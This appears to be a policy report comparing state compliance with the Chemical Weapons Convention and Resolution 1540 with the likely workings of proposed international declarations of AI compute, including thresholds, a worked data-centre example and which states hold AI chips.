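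Most of the eight states that never reported under Resolution 1540 have also been slow to meet their obligations under the Convention. Those states joined the Convention voluntarily, so a dispute over the Security Council's powers can't explain that delay. Of the eight, only North Korea seems likely to have failed to report because it rejects the resolution outright.

The objections may explain some of the early delays, but resistance can't have held many governments back for long. Less than a third of states had reported by the deadline in October 2004, but 45 per cent had done so by early December. Early and Nance write that less than a third reported in the first year, but that figure is right only for the deadline.

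The longer-lasting effect was probably on the 1540 Committee. According to the Arms Control Association, the Council gave it no mandate to assess compliance or impose sanctions. The CSIS slides describe the Committee's approach as "strategic self restraint", in which it used dialogue instead of investigations and gave special attention to developing countries. The limited mandate and the restraint made it easier for states to accept the resolution, but also to ignore it.

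### The lack of any penalty

No state has lost anything concrete for failing to pass a law under the Convention or to report under Resolution 1540. This lack of penalties can explain why so many governments were free to treat these obligations as unimportant, but not why Burundi passed a law and Barbados did not, since neither faced a penalty.

The 2003 plan of action is the closest thing to an experiment. It set a November 2005 deadline for members to finish their laws, and the members committed to decide then on any measures needed to ensure compliance. Other governments and the OPCW's Director-General lobbied some of the late states directly.

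Among the 155 states that were members when the plan began, the number with a national authority rose from 126 to 140 in two years, while the number that had reported legal measures rose only from 94 to 104. Far more states asked for comments on draft laws, so the pressure seems to have led states to start legislation that they didn't finish. States also received a great deal of practical help, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of the deadline.

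When the deadline arrived, the Director-General suggested that the members consider more technical assistance, but he did not propose a penalty. The 20 states that had reported nothing by 2005 and still had no law in 2025 have therefore faced few consequences for the delay.

Early and Nance think the gentle approach was right for Resolution 1540. In their view, governments came to accept the resolution partly because its supporters offered expertise and support and made no threats. A tougher approach might have led some states to report faster and others to defy the resolution openly. Nobody has tried one, so its effects are unknown.

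### A statistical test

Burundi and Barbados might both be unusual, but the 2019 dissertation covered every UN member from 2006 to 2015. Its author built a database of the measures each state had taken under Resolution 1540, then used regression analysis to find which state characteristics were associated with more measures over time.

The dissertation concludes that capacity and incentives both matter. Several of the factors it associates with more implementation concern a state's ability to act, including its economic capacity. Others concern its reasons for acting, such as security interests, political will, membership of an export control group, and having relevant industries or being a transit hub. Larger populations, more activity by non-governmental organisations and membership of other weapons treaties were also associated with more implementation.

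The industry result supports the argument about relevance. States with sensitive materials, suspected weapons programmes or major transit ports had carried out a larger share of their key duties than states in general had of theirs.

Foreign aid was also associated with more implementation. This may be because aid pays for officials and computers, because governments that depend on donors are more eager to please them, or because donors prefer to fund governments that already work well.

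Neighbours also seem to influence each other, since states implemented more when others nearby had done so. Beth Simmons's *International Law and State Behavior* (2000) reported a similar pattern in whether members of the International Monetary Fund kept their promise not to restrict certain payments abroad. Regional influence would help explain why all of Eastern Europe has complete chemical weapons laws while the gaps cluster in Africa. But neighbours also tend to have similar incomes, legal traditions and donors, so it is hard to tell whether they are imitating each other or responding to the same circumstances.

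These results are correlations, and they may partly reflect which states publish their laws online, where the 1540 Committee's experts can find them. Rich states with active civil societies are more likely to publish them there. The dissertation also goes too far in inferring that the world is safer because high-risk states have more of the required measures, since a law can exist without anyone enforcing it.

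### Incapacity or incentives?

These findings bear on an older dispute about why states break international agreements. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that most states intend to keep their promises, and that when they fail, it is usually because the rules are unclear, their capacity is limited or change takes time. They therefore favored clarifying the rules, making performance visible and helping states that struggle over imposing sanctions, which they considered costly and rarely effective.

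George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance is often high because treaties require little that states wouldn't have done anyway, and because states avoid treaties they don't expect to follow. They argued that an agreement requiring real change gives its members more reason to cheat, so it needs a credible threat of punishment.

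Many of the early delays fit the first view. Most founding members that missed the 1997 deadline for initial declarations sent them within months, without any threat. Somalia, Afghanistan and Haiti are plausible cases of real incapacity. Some of the mismatches between exporters' and importers' figures arise because unclear rules lead states to count differently. *Enhancing Implementation of U.N. Security Council Resolution 1540* (2007), a report from Stanford University's CISAC, took a similar approach to the 1540 Committee's difficulties, recommending a permanent expert staff, requests for information adapted to each country and a voluntary fund to help states pay for compliance.

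The rich states with unfinished laws or repeatedly late declarations fit the second view better. Iceland could pass a complete law, and Belgium and Denmark can hardly lack the staff to send a declaration on time. These governments seem not to have valued compliance enough to make the effort. The American limits on inspections also fit, because Congress accepted the treaty but weakened some of the duties it considered most burdensome.

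The better record of the Convention's founding members fits the argument that states avoid treaties they don't expect to follow. States could not opt out of Resolution 1540, and many governments seem to have done little under it beyond what other agreements already required.

The theory that states neglect burdensome duties doesn't easily explain why some states also neglected the easiest ones. A first report under Resolution 1540 takes little work, and a state with no chemical industry can copy much of its law from a neighbour's. If burden were the main obstacle, states would have met these duties first.

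Reporting takes little effort, but it probably brings governments equally little benefit. A government that gains almost nothing from a report and loses almost nothing by skipping it will not work hard to overcome even a minor obstacle. One vacant post or change of minister can then be enough to stop the report, and officials can truthfully give that as the reason. If so, Chayes and Chayes are right about the immediate cause of many failures, and Downs, Rocke and Barsoom are right about why the failures last so long.

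## Did help from the OPCW and the UN close the gaps?

Help from the OPCW improved many laws and probably led some governments to name a national authority sooner, but it did little to make reluctant governments legislate. Under Resolution 1540, few states ask for help through the official channel, and some of those that ask don't get it.

### The 2003 plan of action

The OPCW's most concentrated effort began at the treaty's first review conference in spring 2003, where members agreed to draw up a plan for states that had not finished their laws. They adopted the plan on 24 October 2003. States that still had gaps had until the annual conference of November 2005 to name a national authority, pass the necessary laws and send the OPCW the full text. Each state set its own dates for the steps in between.

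OPCW's *Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII Obligations* (2003) also set a deadline of 1 March 2004 for states that needed assistance to describe what they needed, and for states that could assist to say what they could offer. OPCW staff had to support any member that asked, but only with the existing budget and whatever other members donated.

Under the plan, the members would meet in November 2005 to "consider and decide on any appropriate measures to be taken, if necessary" to ensure compliance, but they didn't specify what those measures might be.

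The most intensive help was a visit to the capital, where OPCW staff usually ran a workshop or training course, met senior officials and worked on the draft law. Other governments received a model law, a first draft or comments on their own text.

By 17 October 2005 the OPCW had responded to requests from 107 states and given 65 of them on-site support. It had also received 152 drafts from 92 states, some of which sent successive versions of the same bill. Thirteen of the 92 had received this help only before the plan began, so 79 is the better figure for the plan.

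Despite all this activity, 60 per cent of members had reported legal measures, one percentage point fewer than at the start.

### Why did so few laws follow?

The percentage fell because new members joined. *Achieving Effective Action on Universality and National Implementation* (Spence 2005) describes a separate plan from the same month to persuade more countries to join the treaty. Nineteen states joined in the next two years, and only one of them had reported a law by October 2005.

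Even among the older members, only ten more states reported measures in two years, whereas the total had risen by 24 in the year before the plan. Some of the 24 were probably reporting existing laws, since the OPCW had sent out a questionnaire on legislation in September 2002. Still, the figures show no sign that the plan made governments legislate faster while it was running.

One reason may be that much of the help came late. The OPCW made 3 visits in the last months of 2003, 22 in 2004 and 41 in 2005. (These add up to 66, but the OPCW gives a total of 65.) The number of drafts it had received rose from 65 to 152 in the last 11 months. A government that got comments on its bill in the summer of 2005 had little chance of getting it through cabinet and parliament by November.

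Slow parliaments were probably not the whole explanation, because no wave of new laws followed over the next few years. The number of states with reported measures rose by 37 between 2005 and 2013, or four to five a year, compared with five to six a year during the plan. The two counts use slightly different definitions, but the difference would have to be large to hide a wave. Many of the drafts eventually became law, but some took up to two decades.

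The most intensive help also did not reach many of the states that needed it. Of the 69 states with no reported measures in October 2005, 22 had received on-site help from the OPCW with their legislation, and another ten had received help from other governments. The remaining 37 had received neither.

Help with drafting reached more of them, as 40 of the 69 were among the 79 states that the OPCW helped with drafts during the plan. A comparison of the OPCW's lists from 2005 and 2025 gives a rough idea of the effect. About 30 per cent of these 40 states still had no reported law in July 2025, compared with about a quarter of the other 29. Papua New Guinea was one of the 40, and twenty years later the OPCW knew of no draft there.

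This comparison doesn't show that the help was useless. Some of the 29 may have had help before the plan or after 2005, and the OPCW concentrated on Africa and Asia, where governments had the most work left to do. But if a lack of drafting skills had been the main obstacle, the states that received drafts should have done noticeably better.

In 2005 the OPCW similarly concluded that technical assistance can improve a state's record only if the state is fully committed to following through, and that a lack of commitment was a particular problem in countries with no chemical weapons or chemical industry. These countries had the weakest reasons to legislate, so the help was least likely to work there.

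### After the deadline

In November 2005 the members called the plan a success and set new targets for 2006. OPCW's *Follow-up to the Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII* (2005) urged late states to explain their difficulties and send a schedule, preferably by the end of the year. If a state still sent nothing, the Executive Council would consult it and ask it to correct this. After that, the members would again consider "any appropriate measures", the same phrase as in 2003.

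The members also changed which states would get help first. States that had no national authority and had sent no information would now get priority for help with naming one. The OPCW was to publish the contact details of every national authority on its website, which would make it easy to see which states had none.

The gap in national authorities has since almost closed. Aid probably helped, but this duty was easy to meet, and the members were applying pressure at the same time.

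OPCW members adopted further decisions on national laws in 2007, 2008 and 2009. In the 2009 decision, they invited annual progress reports and encouraged help tailored to each country. The OPCW says that the criteria members agreed in 2013 helped it move away from a "one-size-fits-all" approach, and that this has already benefited national implementation. But the number of states with complete laws has risen by only about two a year since 2013, which offers little support for that claim.

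### Help with declarations

A different kind of help got a better response. The OPCW searched public sources for chemical plants that governments might have overlooked and sent 97 states reports on what it found. By October 2005, 72 of them had declared plants for the first time, declared more plants, or replied that the plants it found did not have to be declared. The other 25 were still checking, and the OPCW thought that 12 of these would very likely have to declare plants for the first time.

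The OPCW didn't say how many of the 72 declared something new, but about three quarters of the governments had settled the matter. For an official, checking a list of named factories is much less work than searching a whole country for them, and a question about named factories is harder to ignore.

The figures on trade show no such improvement between 2004 and 2019. For about half of the transfers in the 2004 declarations, only one of the two governments had declared the transfer. Where both had declared it, their figures differed by 20 per cent or more in one case out of three. This implies that about two thirds of transfers had a missing or clearly mismatched figure, which is close to the 71 per cent for 2019, although the methods may differ.

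This happened even though the OPCW ran workshops on transfers during the plan. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2015/259* (2015) later included courses for customs officials and online lessons for national authorities among the OPCW activities the EU would support. Training alone can't make two governments count in the same way, though it may have kept the figures from getting worse.

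Punctuality has also not improved. The OPCW aimed to have 76 states submit their annual declarations on past activities on time in both 2022 and 2023, but only 67 did so in the first year and 68 in the second. According to the OPCW's *Programme Performance for the Year 2024* (2025), it then dropped this indicator from its budget. It kept an indicator for how quickly its own staff process declarations, and in 2024 they processed 99.8 per cent within 30 days. The change makes some sense, because the OPCW controls its staff and not its members, but the budget now has no target for what the members do.

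### The tools in use now

The OPCW's present tools address several different obstacles.

| Tool | What it is meant to fix | Use in the year to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Laws and drafts that leave out treaty duties | Comments on texts from six states, and answers to queries from two |
| Legislative review forum | Gaps that officials need to work through with OPCW lawyers | Namibia, São Tomé and Príncipe |
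| Influential Visitors Programme | Bills that lack support among senior decision makers | Marshall Islands |
| Partnerships between national authorities | Offices with little experience | Visits between India and Kenya, Malaysia and Sri Lanka, and the United States and Guatemala |
| Regional conference on legislation | Officials who struggle to persuade colleagues that they need a law | 23 African states |

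The OPCW seems to have spare capacity for legal review, or at least to get few requests for it. Six states sent it legislation for a full review in a year when 63 lacked complete laws. At the height of the 2003 plan, it received 87 drafts in 11 months. There were more unfinished laws then, but not nearly enough to explain the difference.

Some of the newer tools deal directly with countries' motivation to pass laws. At the African conference in April 2025, officials acted out scenarios in which a country has to prosecute someone for a chemical weapons offence without a law against it. The exercise gave them arguments to take back to ministries that may never have thought about the subject.

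The Marshall Islands is the most encouraging recent case. The OPCW had helped it with a draft law during the 2003 plan, but the country passed no law for two decades. In July 2025 a delegation that included three members of parliament visited The Hague, asked the OPCW its remaining questions about the bill and presented a road map for passing it. The bill became law in September.

The visit may well have helped, but the programme is for states in the final stages of adopting a law, so the Marshall Islands might have passed its bill anyway. The method is also slow, because the OPCW held only one such visit that year, for one country.

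Partnerships can take longer to produce results. Kenya received help with drafting during the 2003 plan and exchanged visits with India in 2024–25, but still had no reported law in July 2025. A partner's officials can show Kenyan officials how to run a national authority, but they can't schedule the bill in Kenya's parliament.

The OPCW counted 67 training events and support activities under its Africa programme in 2024 alone. The programme covers the region's needs under the whole treaty, so many of these events may have had nothing to do with legislation.

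### How the 1540 Committee matches requests with offers

The 1540 Committee offers much less help of its own. It mainly passes governments' requests for help to states and organisations that have volunteered to provide it.

Suppose Bhutan wants to fill the blank for export licensing in its matrix. UNICRI (2024), a UN research institute on crime and justice, sets out the steps. Bhutan's officials would download a form, describe the help they want and any related help they have already had, and name the relevant paragraph of the resolution. Bhutan's mission in New York would then send the form to the Committee's chair. (A state can also put its request in a national report or action plan.) The Committee would look for a provider able to draft the law, train the licensing officers or supply software. The Committee's own experts can help write reports, action plans and the request itself.

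In November 2025 the 1540 Committee listed offers of help from 46 states and 20 organisations, but it had received only five new requests that year. It received six in 2020, four in 2021, and four new or updated ones in the year to November 2024. In June 2024 UNICRI counted 14 requests from Africa, eight from the Asia-Pacific region, and seven from Latin America and the Caribbean.

Although there were few requests for help, a July 2021 policy paper listed in the Stimson Center's *All Project Content* found that formal requests were going unmatched despite hundreds of assistance activities on offer around the world. Three years later, the Stimson Center's *UNSCR 1540 at 20 Years* still described help as difficult to obtain through the Committee.

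A university research project, *Lessons on Successful Assistance Matchmaking for Weapons Nonproliferation*, attributes the difficulty of matching requests with donors to both the volume and the variety of requests. Variety is the more convincing reason, since about five requests a year is not many. For example, a donor with money for radiation detectors can do little for a government that wants help with a licensing law.

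In 2025, the UN's counter-terrorism office (UNOCT) ran workshops on action plans for Panama and Costa Rica, according to its *Open briefing for Member States and international, regional and subregional organizations* (2025). Most of the other training the briefing lists concerned nuclear and radiological threats, or how to prevent and respond to attacks. These are reasonable subjects, but teaching them wouldn't fill many of the blanks in Bhutan's matrix. Canada, Finland, France, Kazakhstan, the United States and the EU paid for the work.

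VERTIC offers free legislative drafting help for this resolution too (*Legislative assistance to implement UN Security Council 1540*), so a government that wants a law doesn't have to wait for the Committee to find it a donor.

Governments rarely tell the 1540 Committee what happened to their requests for help, so it is hard to say how many remain unmet. In the year to November 2024, only two states gave the Committee any feedback on the status of their requests.

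### The 2024 reform

The Committee had already revised its procedures for requests in 2010, according to the International Peace Institute's *Guide to UN Counterterrorism* (2012). In 2022 the Security Council directed it to review the matching system again. The work had stalled by March 2024, when several Council members acknowledged that the old problems persisted.

In October 2024 the Committee invited governments and organisations to make new offers of help or update their old ones. In November it approved an update intended to share information about requests, handle replies and get help to states faster. Providers can now use a standard form to describe what they can do (1540 Committee, 2024), which should make mismatches easier to spot.

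There is little sign so far that the reform has had an effect. There were five requests in 2025, only one more than the year before, though the reform was meant more to speed up responses than to attract requests. One of the five, which the 1540 Committee posted in July 2025, came from Benin. Benin still has no reported law under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so at least one persistently late government now wants help with a related duty.

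Faster matching is unlikely to make much difference for the eight states that have never sent a first report. The Committee's experts have for years been willing to help them write one, and they don't need a donor to produce a short report.

### How much credit does aid deserve?

Aid looks more effective than it is because governments that request a visit already have at least one official who cares about the treaty, and they might have passed a law without the visit. But donors also concentrate on the hardest cases, which makes aid look less effective.

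The strongest case for the OPCW's help is that it improved the content of laws. Its staff reported in 2005 that governments often adopted their comments on draft laws in the final text. They had also found that officials readily understood why they should ban chemical weapons, but often not why they needed rules on trade or reporting. A government that drafted alone would probably have left out some of those rules. The OPCW was judging its own work, but the claim is modest and fits the typical gaps in laws at the time.

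There has been little formal evaluation of whether this help closed the gaps. The OPCW's 2005 assessment of its aid relied on its staff's experience and did not compare states that had received help with similar states that hadn't. In 2019 the OPCW's internal oversight office completed five audits, on subjects such as official travel and software licences, and one evaluation, of the OPCW's committees. The UN Evaluation Group's *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* notes that the OPCW adopted an evaluation policy in 2012 but had not published it.

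The cost of this help is also unclear. An archived OPCW home page from around 2023 reports an EU contribution of €5.35 million for helping members carry out the treaty. That sum covers assistance in general, so dividing it by the number of new laws would not show what each law cost.

The OPCW could learn more about whether its visits helped by comparing the states it visited in 2004 with those it visited in 2005. If the first group passed their laws about a year earlier, the visits probably helped. If both groups finished at about the same time, the governments were probably following their own timetables. The test would be imperfect because the keenest governments may have asked first, but all the states compared would have wanted help, since every visit was made at the state's request.

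## What would states have to declare about AI compute, and which states hold it?

No treaty requires states to declare AI chips or data centres, so only proposals describe what a declaration would contain. The most detailed proposal would give each state 120 days to list every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so most states probably have at least one group large enough to declare. The United States and China hold most of the world's AI compute, and a much higher threshold would leave only a handful of states with anything to declare.

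### What the proposals ask for

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group, wrote most of the proposals. It believes that superintelligent AI, if anyone builds it under present conditions, will most likely kill everyone, so it wants an agreement that stops anyone from building it, which would require finding even small groups of chips. Governments that only wanted a rough idea of who has how much compute could ask for far less information.

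*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the institute's draft text. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest training runs, the computations that produce AI models. Each state would send the coalition's technical body a register of its "covered chip clusters", meaning any set of AI chips in one place, or joined by a fast network, with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them.

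The first register would be due 120 days after the agreement takes effect, with updates at least every 90 days that identify individual chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states 30 days to make an initial declaration and requires updates once a year.

States would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, at home or abroad, and wait for approval. As written, this rule has no minimum size, so it would apply to a university moving one server across town. The commentary on the draft suggests a looser rule, under which states would make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales but would not have to register every loose chip.

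Before anyone starts a training run of more than 10²² arithmetic operations, the state would have to file a separate report giving the technical body the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the total computation. Sixteen H100s could do that much computation in about a week, so a run at a laboratory too small for the chip register could still require a report.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related version of the text, appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It keeps the 16-unit threshold and the 120 days, but states would report to a new International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member council. In the November 2025 draft, the council starts with only the United States and China, each with a veto. The agency would keep training reports confidential unless it found a violation, while the coalition's technical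 body would share them with the United States and China. A third country might well be more forthcoming with the agency.

An earlier paper from the institute, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), is less specific. It proposes that states report where their AI data centres are, count the chips in them and keep a registry up to date. Inspectors would then look for a random sample of the chips. Owners or operators would register their chips with "a central regulator" and update the entry after every sale. Scher and Thiergart considered thresholds of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents and concluded that nobody could yet say which was right.

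They recommend tracking chips rather than data centres, as does MIRI's *Summary* of the paper from March 2026. Most data centres do little or no AI work, and a full list of the larger ones would include buildings that run governments' classified networks. A state could probably hide a site with 5,000 chips, which draws only about 6 megawatts. Fewer than 20 factories make the chips, so new chips are comparatively easy to track from the start.

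The third proposal is *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford University report by Harack, Trager and colleagues. It is mainly about how one state could check another's declarations. Satellite images and intelligence could reveal sites missing from a declaration, while cameras and seals could show that nobody had changed the hardware at a declared site. Harack and colleagues treat how much hardware to cover as a political choice, since exempting weaker chips makes an agreement easier to carry out but leaves some AI work outside it. For now, they advise states to start tracking AI chips, even if they keep the data to themselves.

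| Proposal | What the state reports | Smallest cluster covered | Who receives it | First deadline | Office at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Location, type, number, serial numbers and connections of chips | Just over 16 H100-equivalents | Technical body of a coalition led by the US and China | 120 days | "Domestic authorities" |
| Scher and Thiergart | Locations of AI data centres and chip counts | Left open | "A central regulator", for owners' reports | None given | Not specified |
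| Harack and colleagues | Depends on the agreement | Left to negotiators | Depends on the agreement | None given | Left to states |

In the most detailed proposal, owners would report to "domestic authorities", but Scher and colleagues don't say which office that would be or what law would let it demand the data. They cite precedents instead, including the American act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. That act is an awkward model for a 120-day deadline, since the American declaration of chemical plants was three years late.

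Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist and sketch a slower, hypothetical path. The United States and China would begin by tracking chips and making "limited declarations" of what they found. Later they would exchange confidential yearly accounts of their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of the data centres involved. Other states could then voluntarily declare how many data centres they have above an agreed size. A first AI compute declaration would probably resemble these limited disclosures more than a register of serial numbers.

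### One data centre, counted in H100-equivalents

Suppose a state joins the institute's draft agreement on 1 January. It has a small data centre on the edge of its capital. A local property company owns the building, and a subsidiary of a foreign cloud company operates the data centre. The operator has one server with eight H100s and two servers that each have eight A100s (an older Nvidia chip), and it rents time on them to 40 customers. A university keeps its own server with eight A100s in the same building.

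The draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format. An A100 performs 312 trillion, so it counts as about 0.32 of an H100.

| Owner | Chips | Trillion operations per second | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 8 H100s | 7,920 | 8.00 |
| Operator | 16 A100s | 4,992 | 5.04 |
| University | 8 A100s | 2,496 | 2.52 |
| **Total on 1 January** | **32 chips** | **15,408** | **15.56** |
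| Start-up, from 10 June | 8 A100s | 2,496 | 2.52 |
| **Total from 10 June** | **40 chips** | **17,904** | **18.08** |

In January the building holds 32 AI chips, but their combined computing power is just under 16 H100-equivalents, so the state doesn't have to register them. On 10 June a start-up installs one more server of old chips, which takes the total past 16 and makes the whole building a covered cluster.

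None of the three owners reaches the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents alone. The operator has 13.04, and the university and the start-up have 2.52 each. A national law that required only owners above the threshold to declare their holdings would therefore miss all three. To cover them, the law would have to put the duty on whoever runs the building, or require every owner to report so that an official could add up the figures.

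Chips often come in servers of eight, so two servers of H100s contain exactly 16. The draft defines a covered cluster as one with more than 16 H100-equivalents, but elsewhere it lets small groups of chips go unmonitored only if they have less than 16. The definition probably prevails, which would exempt the two servers, but a real treaty would need to settle the point.

It takes fewer newer chips to reach the threshold. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2,250 trillion operations per second in the same format, so a server with eight of them equals about 18 H100s. A firm that replaced its two H100 servers with one B200 server would newly have to make a declaration, even though it would have half as many chips.

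The draft also uses a second unit, borrowed from American export controls, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in the format. An H100 scores 990 × 16, or 15,840. The threshold in this unit is 253,440, or 16 H100s. Because 16 H100s also have a combined speed of 15,840 trillion operations per second, an official could mistake that figure for the threshold in the export-control unit and set it at a single chip.

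### Who holds the facts?

The state can't fill in its register from its own files, because the facts about this one building are spread among several companies.

| Fact | Who holds it | Does the register require it? | Law the state would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip types, numbers and serial numbers | Each owner, with a second record at the seller | Yes | A duty on owners and operators to report, and a power to demand sales records |
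| Connections between chips | Operator | Yes | The same duty to report |
| Location | Operator and property company | Yes | The same duty, with property records as a check |
| Owner of each server | Owners, and the operator's contracts with them | No | A law creating an ownership registry |
| Operator | Operator and the company register | No | Ordinary company law may be enough |
| Cloud customers and their work | Operator for names and bills, customers for the work itself | No, but inspectors may ask about the work | A power that overrides confidentiality clauses and fits data protection law |
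| Arrivals, departures and failures | Owners, operator and shippers | Yes, through updates and transfer notices | A continuing duty to notify, with short deadlines |

The foreign parent may keep the operator's equipment list abroad. The fictional state would still have to declare the chips, because the duty covers everything within its jurisdiction, whoever owns it. The state's law would need to require the local subsidiary to obtain the list.

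Sales records can be used to check what owners report. Scher and colleagues suggest collecting several years of them from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. If the university forgot to report its server, the seller's invoice would show that the chips had entered the country. But it wouldn't show where the chips are now, since the university might have sold them or moved them to another building.

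Information about customers is the most delicate part of a declaration. The register leaves customers out, but the draft also lets inspectors verify what the chips in a covered cluster are doing, and one method it lists is for the operator to declare the work. A cloud company knows who pays for its chips and how long they run, but it may not know what a customer computes on them. To find out, the authority might have to ask 40 customers, some of them in other countries.

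The deadlines add more work. The first register is due on 1 May, and the building isn't on it. The state must give notice of the start-up's move by 27 May, two weeks before the server arrives on 10 June. The building then appears in the next update, due by 30 July. Someone has to notice on 10 June that the total has passed 16, and only the operator is likely to know.

Suppose an H100 fails in September. It stays on the register at full value, because the draft counts broken chips as working until the technical body certifies their destruction. In November the start-up moves out and takes its server, which brings the total back to 15.56. The draft forbids states from splitting a cluster to bring it below the threshold, so officials may have to judge whether the start-up left for business reasons.

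### Why 16, and would it stay there?

The institute set the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents as a compromise. A cluster of that size would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the point at which the draft bans training, so smaller, undeclared clusters would be of little use for evading the ban. Very few private individuals own that much hardware. A lower threshold would be safer, but small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think that locating sites with 10,000 chips is probably easy, are unsure about 1,000, and expect it to become quite difficult below 100.

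Under the proposed timetable, authorities would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would still be tracking down the smallest covered clusters in the second year. Owners are supposed to report much earlier, but a state still finding clusters in its second year can't have sent a complete register on day 120.

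The threshold could also change quickly. The head of the technical body could lower it immediately if delay posed a security risk, although the change would lapse after 30 days unless the coalition's council approved it. The draft's commentary mentions 8 H100-equivalents as a possible lower limit. A cut to 8 in January would make the fictional data centre declarable months before the start-up arrived. A national law that copied the threshold of 16 would then be out of date, as many copied lists of scheduled chemicals were after 2020.

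Better training methods also push the threshold down. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to about a third of its previous level each year. If that continued, a threshold meant to catch the same abilities would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to less than one within three years. The draft bans some AI research partly to prevent this. An agreement that only required declarations would have no research ban, so its threshold would gradually miss more of what mattered or cover more ordinary owners.

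### Which states hold AI compute?

There is no official count of AI compute by country. In 2025 Pilz and colleagues published a list of about 500 AI supercomputers, which Scher and colleagues use to estimate how chips are spread among sites. The United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power on the list, China about 15 per cent, and all other countries about 10 per cent. These shares are a rough guide, because the list covered at most a fifth of the world's AI supercomputing power and companies have built a great deal since.

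China's share is especially uncertain. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into the country by late 2025. Even the lower figure is more than 6,000 times the declaration threshold.

The New York Times reported in June 2025 that 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI, citing a count by Oxford University researchers. Many more states would have something to declare at the institute's threshold, because it would cover every supercomputer, and because a university, bank or ministry can own a covered cluster without any large data centre nearby.

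The next table gives the cost of the chips alone, at the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100. The last column is an estimate from these costs and the Oxford count, because nobody has surveyed clusters of every size.

| Threshold for one cluster, in H100-equivalents | Cost of the chips | States with something to declare |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | Most UN members, probably well over 100 |
| 10,000 | About $310 million | A few dozen at most |
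| 100,000 | About $3.1 billion | A handful, including the United States and China |

Data on power capacity support the middle estimate. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 figure of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts, most of which were not AI sites. Ten megawatts can power roughly 8,000 H100s. The number of data centres this large has certainly grown since then, but they cluster in countries with cheap electricity, good networks and large technology markets.

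Relatively few facilities hold the vast majority of AI chips, so lowering the threshold from 10,000 chips to 16 would bring in many more governments but comparatively few chips. The high threshold is clearly better for an agreement meant to show the balance of computing power. An agreement meant to stop secret training has a stronger reason to set a low threshold, because someone could evade a high one by linking many small sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each, which could together do the work of one site with 100,000.

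### What do governments already know?

The United States briefly required something close to a domestic AI compute declaration. Under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, companies had to report the location and total power of any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 101,000 H100 chips at their 16-bit speed, or more than 6,000 times the institute's threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

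Export licensing is the other main source. To get a licence, a seller generally has to tell its own government what it is shipping, how much, to whom and for what purpose. American controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them have covered dozens of countries in recent years. These controls also define an AI chip by its total performance, its performance relative to its size and whether the maker markets it for data centres. Scher and Thiergart use that definition in their proposal.

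But licences leave large gaps. They don't cover chips that American firms buy for use in the United States, where most of the compute is, or chips that Chinese firms make for the Chinese market. They record only the original sale, so they don't show later resales or moves. Smuggled chips have either no licence or one that lists a false destination.

In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of the millions of AI chips already in use. Sellers' invoices, universities' purchasing records and electricity bills contain much of the information needed, but a government would have to collect and match them. For a country that imports all its chips, the best official record of its AI compute may be the US government's export licence records.

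## What do these records predict for AI compute declarations?

If states signed a treaty to declare their AI compute and prepared no better than they did for the Chemical Weapons Convention, about a third of them would probably still owe a declaration 18 months after it took effect. Those states might hold less than 1 per cent of the world's AI chips or more than 75 per cent, depending almost entirely on whether the United States was one of them. Two recent cases in the European Union give little sign that governments have become faster at this kind of work since the 1990s.

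### Which causes of delay would be weaker or stronger?

The United States would face different obstacles from a country whose only AI chips are in a university server room. The table therefore separates large and small holders, and compares how strongly each cause would affect AI compute declarations with how strongly it affected chemical ones.

| Cause of delay | Large holders of AI chips | Small holders |
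|---|---|---|
| Low priority | Weaker | Equal |
| No law to compel firms | Equal | Equal |
| Too few staff | Equal | Stronger |
| Difficulty of finding what to declare | Weaker | Equal |
| Rented capacity and foreign owners | Stronger | Stronger |
| Commercial and military secrecy | Stronger | Equal |
| Thresholds that go out of date | Weaker | Stronger |
| Objections to the agreement itself | Stronger | Equal |
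| No penalty | Equal, unless the treaty adds one | Equal, unless the treaty adds one |

Low political priority best explains the gaps in chemical declarations, and in small states it would probably do as much harm to AI compute declarations. A minister there would gain as little from registering a university's 24 H100s as from passing a law on nerve agents. In the United States and China, AI is already a leading political subject, so neither government would forget the declaration. But political attention can also delay a bill. The American chemical weapons act was popular, and the House attached it to a sanctions bill that the President vetoed.

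AI compute declarations would also need a law, and the United States has revoked the 2023 order that partly substituted for one.

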